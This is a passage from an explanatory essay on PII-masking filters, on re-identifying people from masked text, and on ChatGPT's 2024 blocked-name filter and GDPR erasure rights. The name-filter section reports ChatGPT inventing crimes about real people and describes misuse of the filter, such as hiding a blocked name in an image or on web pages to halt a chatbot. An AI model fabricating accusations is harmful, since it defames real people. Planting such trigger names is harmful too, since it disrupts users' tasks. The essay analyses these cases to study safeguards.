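Uppala recommends against using the filter for non-Latin scripts, because its F1 for people's names in encyclopedia-style text was 3.8% in Persian and 2.7% in Ukrainian. I would put less weight on this result, because encyclopedias mostly name public figures, whom Privacy Filter should leave unmasked, and the filter scored only 39.7% even in English. It also scored slightly higher in Hindi (26.8%), which uses a non-Latin script, than in French. On OpenAI's synthetic texts, it scored 87.8% in Arabic and 89.5% in Russian. Anyone masking private letters in those languages still has to test the filter on similar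 letters.

In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) compared Privacy Filter with a smaller detector they built at Cisco. They set each detector to raise a false alarm in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At that setting, Privacy Filter found about 99% of the email addresses in two test sets, and 95% and 87% of the phone numbers. It processed 6 texts a second on one AI chip, compared with 60 for Cisco's model. Using few parameters per token doesn't guarantee speed, because the chip still has to hold all 1.5 billion and fetch different ones for different tokens.

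### What a recall of 98.08% leaves in the text

A recall of 98.08% means that the filter misses 1.92% of what it should mask. Suppose a document has ten identifiers, the filter has the same chance of catching each one, and its misses are independent. The chance that at least one identifier stays in the document is

1 − 0.9808¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

About 18% of such documents would keep at least one identifier. With 50 identifiers per document, the share would be 62%. The calculation uses token recall as the recall for whole identifiers, which slightly overstates the filter's performance because a filter can catch a first name and miss the surname.

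In practice, the filter's misses occur in clusters. If it fails to recognise an unusual surname once, it will probably miss it again further down the page. The model card warns that the filter may miss uncommon names, names that follow regional customs, initials, and personal data in text with a messy layout. These problems tend to affect a whole document, or all the documents about one person.

The number of affected documents depends on whether the misses cluster. In 1,000 documents with ten identifiers each, the filter would miss about 192 of the 10,000 identifiers. If the misses were independent, they would affect about 176 documents. If the filter missed every identifier in each affected document, they would affect only about 20. Fewer people would then be exposed, but all their identifiers would be visible, and people whose names are rare in the training data would be more likely to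 be among them.

Recall can therefore be high on average but much lower on one kind of text. When OpenAI wrote out the digits of phone numbers and other details as words, as in a call transcript, recall fell to 67.4%. At that rate, 98% of documents with ten such details would still have at least one unmasked. A company that masks call transcripts needs to measure recall on its own transcripts, and to count the documents and people affected as well as the tokens missed.

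### Masking a prompt before it leaves the computer

The guardrails on watsonx check a prompt for PII once it has reached IBM's platform. A filter on the user's own computer can mask the prompt before anyone else receives it. Suppose a manager wants a chatbot to carry out this request:

> Write to May Lund and tell her that Omar Haddad will replace her on the Basel project.

A detector on the manager's computer finds the names. The software replaces them with numbered placeholders and keeps a list of which placeholder belongs to whom. It then sends this version:

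> Write to [PERSON_1] and tell her that [PERSON_2] will replace her on the Basel project.

The chatbot drafts a letter that begins "Dear [PERSON_1]", and the software puts the names back before the manager reads it. Without the numbers, both people would appear as [PERSON], and the chatbot could not keep track of who was replacing whom.

The list must stay on the user's side. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) advises its staff to keep it in memory or a secure local store and never send it to the model. The laboratory's sample code gives each exact string its own placeholder, so "May Lund" and "Ms Lund" would look like two people to the chatbot. To avoid this, software has to recognise that both names refer to the same person.

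A chat program usually resends all the earlier messages with each new one, so if it masks only the newest message, the names in earlier messages still leave the computer. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) avoids this by keeping two copies of the conversation, one with real details for the user and one with replacements for the model.

SurrogateShield replaces personal data with realistic stand-ins instead of placeholders, so "May Lund" might become "Ashley Wise". On a measure of text similarity, messages with stand-ins scored 94.85% and those with placeholders 81.59%. The measure favours stand-ins almost by design, since an invented name resembles a real name more than a placeholder does. The scores also don't show that the answers were better.

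Stand-ins do help when a model has to calculate with the masked details. If the two dates in "move the meeting from 3 May to 10 May" become [DATE_1] and [DATE_2], the model cannot tell that the delay is a week. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) describes a system that can shift all the dates in a document by the same number of days, which preserves their order and the gaps between them. The system then shifts the dates in the model's answer back. For phone and card numbers, it uses encryption that turns one number into another of the same format, and only the user has the key.

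The system found 97.9% of the personal details in its tests and protected 95.2% of those it found, or about 93% of the total. It doesn't replace some details, including incomplete dates such as "20th September". When the model's answers repeated a stand-in for a personal detail, the system restored the original almost every time.

If restoration fails, a stand-in is more dangerous than a placeholder. A letter that begins "Dear [PERSON_1]" is obviously wrong, but the manager may send one that begins "Dear Ms Wise" because it looks finished.

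### Presidio and Microsoft's cloud filter

Presidio also runs on the user's own computer. It combines patterns for structured details such as card numbers with spaCy, an open-source language tool that finds names and places. Some patterns include a checksum, a calculation that most mistyped or random numbers fail. *Hardening x402* (2026) explains that Presidio's confidence scores are weights that each detector assigns, such as 0.85 or 1.0 for a pattern, and not probabilities. A threshold of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the flagged items are right.

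Presidio's rules are easy to inspect and extend. An office that uses case numbers of the form AB-1234 can add a pattern for them in minutes, whereas Privacy Filter would need labelled examples and further training. Presidio also doesn't need an AI chip. However, it is weak at using context to identify personal data, especially in languages other than English.

Microsoft also offers PII detection as a cloud service, Azure Language. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London, compared it with Presidio and ten other tools two months before the release of Privacy Filter. The researchers wrote synthetic conversations about invented people whose characteristics came from US census data. After each tool had masked the text, they had GPT-4.1 try to identify each person.

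A person counted as identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details that fewer than five people in the United States would share them. The texts stated the details in a standard form or an unusual one, such as slang or odd spacing, or only implied them.

| Tool | Standard form | Unusual form | Implied only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100% | 98% | 32% |
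| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure Language | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a masking prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |

Azure protected people best, but it also deleted a lot of harmless text. It worked about equally well in English, Spanish and Chinese. With Presidio, the share of people identified was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, on a smaller set of texts.

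A cloud filter has to receive the unmasked text, so it exposes the personal data to the company running the filter instead of the AI provider. That may be acceptable for a firm that already keeps its email with Microsoft and wants to hide customers' names from a different AI provider, but it makes little sense for someone who wants to keep the text on their own systems.

### What masking does to the answers

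Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, measured how masking affects answer quality. They gave five models 6,210 questions from eleven tests, with and without masking, and restored the original words before marking the answers. Their tool used consistent placeholders, so "London" became the same location marker throughout a text.

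The loss was mostly below five percentage points on tests of school science, common sense and following instructions. It was far greater on RGB, a test in which a model has to find the answer in documents supplied with the question. RGB scores fell by 22 points for the weakest model and 47 for GPT-4o mini. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, all five models did as well as before or better. Deußer and colleagues suggest that removing names can stop a model from making false associations.

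Numbered placeholders did much better than a single marker such as "[REDACTED]". Telling the model that the prompt had been masked made no noticeable difference.

Masking only private details would probably cause smaller losses than these. The researchers' tool also masked public places and people, and a question about the capital of France is hard to answer without the word "France". Privacy Filter should leave such words in the text. However, the most capable models in the study had the largest losses, and today's models are even more capable.

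Masking can also improve answers. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a government helpdesk assistant that answers questions by looking up old support tickets. After the developers replaced names and project codes in the tickets with placeholders labelled by type, the assistant stopped copying a previous applicant's details into new answers and wrote reusable templates instead. During a live test, however, it reproduced a technician's full name. The masking had relied on patterns and a list of 417 usernames, and neither covered full names in email signatures.

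Some questions can't be answered without the detail that a filter removes. A chatbot can't recommend a restaurant near [ADDRESS_1], and substituting the wrong city makes the answer useless. For such questions, SurrogateShield changes only the house number, by two to eight. The answer stays useful, but the provider still learns which street the user is asking about. If the question concerns a sensitive subject such as HIV or domestic violence, the software replaces the whole address.

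### Identifying people from what remains

Even with perfect recall, Privacy Filter would leave other clues to a person's identity, because it has no category for their job, illness, employer or family. In a prompt from the bakery owner, it could mask her name and phone number but would leave her mention of the town's only bakery. OpenAI describes the filter as "not an anonymization tool". The company adds that using it doesn't certify compliance with any rules, and that organisations still need to review their own policies where the stakes are high.

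A few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone. Krčo and colleagues cite a finding from 2000 that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. In their own experiment, they removed all direct identifiers from some texts and left up to nine indirect ones, such as occupation, state and marital status. In texts with nine indirect identifiers, GPT-4.1 could still identify about 60% of the people after Presidio had masked the text.

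The researchers chose people with unusual combinations of characteristics, so the rates for average people would be lower. But the attacker in the experiment had only the text. Someone who knows the bakery owner, or who can search the local news, would need fewer clues.

A filter can remove indirect clues if it is given specific facts to look for. Krčo and colleagues tested a method in which one language model tries to guess facts about the person and another rewrites the text to prevent this, over several rounds. With an exact list of the relevant facts, 2% of people remained identifiable from texts that gave details in a standard form, compared with 56% with the general list of PII types that Presidio uses. Removing the clues also defeats the purpose of a question that is about them, such as one about a rare illness.

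Under the EU's GDPR, data is anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person, directly or indirectly. Text with placeholders is usually only pseudonymous, especially while someone keeps the list that restores the names, and pseudonymous data is still personal data. A company that masks its prompts therefore reduces its risk but still has to comply with the regulation.

Writing style can also identify an author, even when a text contains no names or personal details. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite blog posts and reviews in a less distinctive style. This reduced the F1 score of author-identification software by 60–70%, and the posts stayed readable.

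*Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) found that the most recent language models can often identify an author from a single text if they already know the author's writing. Rewriting the text helped less for these authors. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right author for 32 of 34 stories by writers it rated as very familiar, and for an average of 27.5 after another model had disguised the style. The risk is greatest for people who have published a lot under their own name or a known pseudonym. People whose writing has never been online are much harder to recognise by style, but the study found that more writers become identifiable as models improve.

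## ChatGPT's blocked names and the right to erasure

Masking a prompt protects the people a user mentions, but it can't stop a chatbot from answering with something false or private about them. In late November 2024, ChatGPT users found what looked like a blunt safeguard against such answers. If they asked who David Mayer was, ChatGPT stopped partway through its reply, deleted the text it had already shown and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024). Users soon found five other names that had the same effect.

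| Name | Best-known bearer | Reported dispute over ChatGPT | Early December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | False claim of bribery | Blocked |
| Jonathan Turley | US law professor | False claim of sexual harassment | Blocked |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None | Blocked |
| David Faber | US television anchor | None | Blocked |
| Guido Scorza | Italian lawyer and privacy regulator | None over false claims | Blocked |
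| David Mayer | Several people | None | Unblocked |

### Whose names they were

Hood's name was probably the first on the list. He had worked at Note Printing Australia, a company tied to Australia's central bank, and his lawyers say he reported bribery there to the authorities. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT instead listed him among the people found guilty. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that OpenAI settled the matter in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica's reporters encountered the block on his name a few months later.

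*Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024) describes a similar fabrication. ChatGPT wrote that someone had accused Turley of harassment on a trip to Alaska while he was teaching at a particular university. The trip never took place, he has never worked at that university, and the *Washington Post* article ChatGPT cited doesn't exist. Turley didn't sue, and says OpenAI never contacted him.

He suggests that all the blocked people were the subject of false stories, but the news reports document such stories only about him and Hood. Zittrain has lectured on the right to be forgotten but said he had not asked OpenAI to exclude him, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024). Scorza sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority, as Mind Matters notes, and often tests privacy rules on himself. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI over a false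 claim of embezzlement, but ChatGPT still produced his name when Ars Technica tried it.

The block on the name David Mayer is the hardest to explain. Some users suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, had requested it, but he denied this. Others thought it concerned a theatre professor in Manchester who had died in 2023. OpenAI said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name and prevented it from appearing in responses", and the company lifted the block by 3 December. It would not discuss the other names, and said only that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy.

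### A check outside the model

OpenAI has not explained how the block worked, but users' tests suggest a simple design:

1. The model writes its answer piece by piece, and ChatGPT displays each piece.
2. Separate software compares the growing answer with a list of names.
3. If a name matches, the software deletes the answer, shows an error and ends the chat.

Ars Technica reported that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies use its models, or on its test site for developers. This is the best evidence that the check sat outside the model, because if OpenAI had trained its models to avoid the names, the problem would probably have appeared in those places too.

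Other tests suggest that OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that ChatGPT also failed when a user typed the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it. In that test, the name would have appeared only in the answer. Zittrain likewise found that a question would fail if his name was the answer (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024). The tests can't rule out that OpenAI checked prompts as well, because when a prompt names someone, the answer usually does too.

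The software also seems to have matched exact strings rather than identifying people. The Wall Street Journal found that it blocked "David Mayer" but not "David de Rothschild".

Such a check has one advantage over post-training, because users can sometimes talk a model out of a refusal but can't change the result of a string comparison by arguing. When The New York Times asked ChatGPT about the earlier failures, it replied that it wasn't sure what had happened, as one would expect if the software that stopped it was not part of the model.

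### What a name filter gets wrong

Many people can share a full name, so a filter that blocks a name to protect one person can also block others. Ars Technica guesses that hundreds or even thousands of people are called David Mayer. If 500 people share a name and one of them needs protection, the filter blocks the other 499 by mistake, so its precision, measured per person, is 0.2%.

The professor in Manchester had already suffered from this kind of error. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias, and the professor's family told The New York Times that he had faced frozen payments, blocked letters and disrupted travel for years. No evidence links ChatGPT's block to him, but both the watch list and the block treated a name as if it identified one person.

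The filter also stopped tasks that revealed nothing about anyone. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Futurism reported that one user entered the name as their own in ChatGPT's settings, and the chatbot wouldn't acknowledge it.

Anyone who knew a blocked name could also use it to interrupt someone else's chat. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user might not have known why. Ars Technica points out that a website could add a blocked name to its pages to keep ChatGPT from reading them.

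A narrower rule would block a name only when it appears near a particular accusation. But a filter that looked for "Brian Hood" near "bribery" would block both the false claim that he took part and the true statement that he reported it. Telling the two apart requires a classifier or a guard model to interpret the sentence, and these can make errors too.

The filter could also miss a false story that leaves out the name, such as an accusation against "the owner of the town's only bakery".

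The block did not change the model's weights, so whatever the model had associated with Hood or Turley remained in them. A company using the same model through the API could still have received a false answer about either man.

### Correction, erasure and the duty of accuracy

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company to correct inaccurate data about them (Article 16) or to erase their data (Article 17). They can have data erased only on certain grounds, for example if the company processed it unlawfully or no longer needs it, and subject to exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. Article 5(1)(d) also requires companies to keep personal data accurate even without a request, and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data promptly.

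A name filter blocks false claims without correcting them. After the block, ChatGPT no longer accused Turley of harassment, but it couldn't describe his books either. He asks whether people should have a "positive right to be known" as well as a right to be forgotten, and says US law has no established precedent for a right to be known. In Europe, Article 16 of the GDPR comes closer to what he wants, because it aims to have false information corrected rather than suppressed.

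The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested these rules in two complaints. The first, in April 2024, was that ChatGPT got a public figure's date of birth wrong. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block the data on certain prompts, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025).

The second complaint is much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, although he does have three sons and his home town is Trondheim, as the answer said. He wrote to OpenAI and received a standard reply. In its complaint to Norway's data protection authority, noyb (2025) asked the regulator to:

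- order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen
- restrict the use of his data during the investigation
- consider a fine

The model may have guessed the true details about Holmen rather than memorised them, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. Luo and colleagues found models guessing email addresses in this way. The difference may not matter for the accuracy rule, because someone reading the answer would connect it to him, and the correct details would make the rest more believable.

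ChatGPT had stopped producing the story by the time noyb complained, because OpenAI had made it search the web when users asked about people. noyb argues that this is not enough, because the false data may still be inside the model and the GDPR covers data a company keeps internally as well as data it shows to others. It also argues that OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes is no substitute for accuracy.

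### When a trained model counts as anonymous

noyb's argument depends on whether a model's weights contain personal data at all. If they don't, a person has nothing in the weights to erase, and only the training data and the outputs are at issue.

The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, for an opinion on personal data in AI models. The EDPB adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) two weeks after ChatGPT's block on the name David Mayer drew public attention. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Personal data, including inaccurate data that the model has inferred statistically, can remain "absorbed" in the weights even though no single weight records a name or a birthday.

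A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data directly from it, or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. This must hold for every person whose data was used to train the model. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

The words "for any data subject" make this a strict test. If an attacker can recover the phone numbers of 0.01% of the ten million people in a model's training data, 1,000 people are exposed, and the model is not anonymous despite the low rate.

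A name filter reduces only the second risk. The EDPB notes that measures on outputs may not stop someone with access to the model from extracting data directly. That matters less for ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI keeps on its own servers, than for an open model such as Apertus, where users can skip the output filter its developers promised. The EDPB therefore expects regulators to require different levels of testing for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can use. It also warns that passing a test proves resistance only to the attacks in that test.

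A company can often process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's own interests and rights don't outweigh. The EDPB's opinion also says that output filters for personal data can help a developer pass this balancing test. Other safeguards it lists include post-training techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data, and a procedure for people to report that a model has memorised their details.

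But the EDPB treats these as additional safeguards, which a developer must not confuse with its existing legal duties. The EDPB doesn't decide whether blocking someone's name satisfies a request for erasure. It says a developer may have to tell companies that deploy its model about a correction or erasure. A block in ChatGPT alone would not reach those companies.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine the developer, order it to erase part of the dataset or, as a last resort, order it to erase the whole dataset or the model. Any order must be proportionate, and the EDPB allows regulators to consider whether it is technically and financially feasible, although high cost doesn't make the model lawful.

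### Italy's fine and the Rome judgment

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had by then spent more than a year and a half investigating ChatGPT. It issued an emergency ban in spring 2023, after a breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. In December 2024, it announced a €15 million fine. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, it had concluded that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and failed to inform people properly. The Garante also accused OpenAI of not reporting the breach to it, and ordered the company to run a media campaign about how it trains its models.

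The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The full reasoning, published in May, shows that the court ruled on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). In PPC Land's words, the court found that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the annulment, incorrectly describes the court as overturning the substance of the decision.

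The dispute over jurisdiction comes from the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which the regulator in the country of a company's main European establishment normally leads cross-border cases. For OpenAI, that regulator would normally be Ireland's, because the company opened an office there in September 2023, after the breach but before the fine. noyb anticipated this problem in the Holmen complaint, arguing that the Dublin office mostly handled sales and had no real power over the model, so Norway could act against the American company directly. As support, it cited the Garante's decision to open another investigation of OpenAI without using the one-stop shop. The Rome judgment weakens that example, although an Italian court can't bind the Norwegian regulator.

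The judgment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully. Even if the court had upheld the fine, that would not have settled whether a company can answer an erasure request with a filter, because the reported grounds for the fine were about training, transparency and the breach.

### Is hiding the data enough?

noyb's lawyers say that AI companies can't just "hide" false information from users while still processing it internally. The unlearning tests by Boglioni and colleagues give them some support, since attacks could bring back details that the models had stopped revealing. A filter outside the model doesn't even attempt to change the weights, and the data can reappear if the filter fails or the company sells access without it.

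Blocking a name with a filter can protect a person on the day of their request, and it avoids the computation needed to retrain the model. If the developers of Apertus received 1,000 valid erasure requests a year and retrained the larger model separately for each, they would need about 6 billion GPU hours, or 685,000 chips running all year.

Search engines offer a partial precedent, because the European right to be forgotten requires them to remove certain links from their results but leaves the pages themselves online. If the law is meant to stop people from finding harmful information under someone's name, a chatbot filter can do much the same. The comparison is weaker for storage, because a search engine usually removes a link to somebody else's page, while OpenAI controls both the filter and the model behind it. ChatGPT's block also ended the chat, while removing a link leaves the other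 search results in place.

However, developers don't have to retrain a model for each request. They can collect requests, delete the data from the corpus, and use a filter until they train their next planned model without it. Relatedly, the EDPB suggests a delay between collecting data and training on it, to give people time to exercise their rights.

Retraining would help Holmen less than it would help someone whose real phone number is in the corpus. Presumably no web page said that he had killed his children, so there was no page to delete. Models tend to generate false details about people who appear little in their training data, and removing the few true facts about him could make another false claim more likely. noyb asked for fine-tuning, which might stop the false answer but leave traces in the weights, the outcome noyb objects to.

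| Measure | True private detail from the corpus | Invented accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Name filter in one product | Hidden there, still in the weights | Hidden there if the answer uses the name |
| Fine-tuning | Less likely to appear, perhaps recoverable | Less likely to appear |
| Retraining without the person's data | Removed if no copies remain | May appear again |
| Web search before answering | Can make it easier to find | Less likely if reliable pages exist |

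I think filtering outputs is a reasonable remedy for an invented accusation if the filter distinguishes between people with the same name and covers every service that uses the model. It is a much weaker remedy for a true private detail, because someone may still be able to extract that detail from the weights. OpenAI promises less than erasure in either case. It says people can ask it to remove verifiable personal data "from model outputs" but doesn't mention the weights.

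Regulators have sometimes accepted less than full correction. When the Garante allowed ChatGPT to return to Italy in April 2023, OpenAI had given people a way to have inaccurate information erased, but said that correcting it was technically impossible.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed going further in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, developers who found sensitive data, such as health records, in an AI model despite their precautions would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could leave the data in the model but would have to prevent it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. This would write a limited version of the developers' argument into the GDPR, but a filter like the one on David Mayer's name would not meet the condition because it didn't cover the API.
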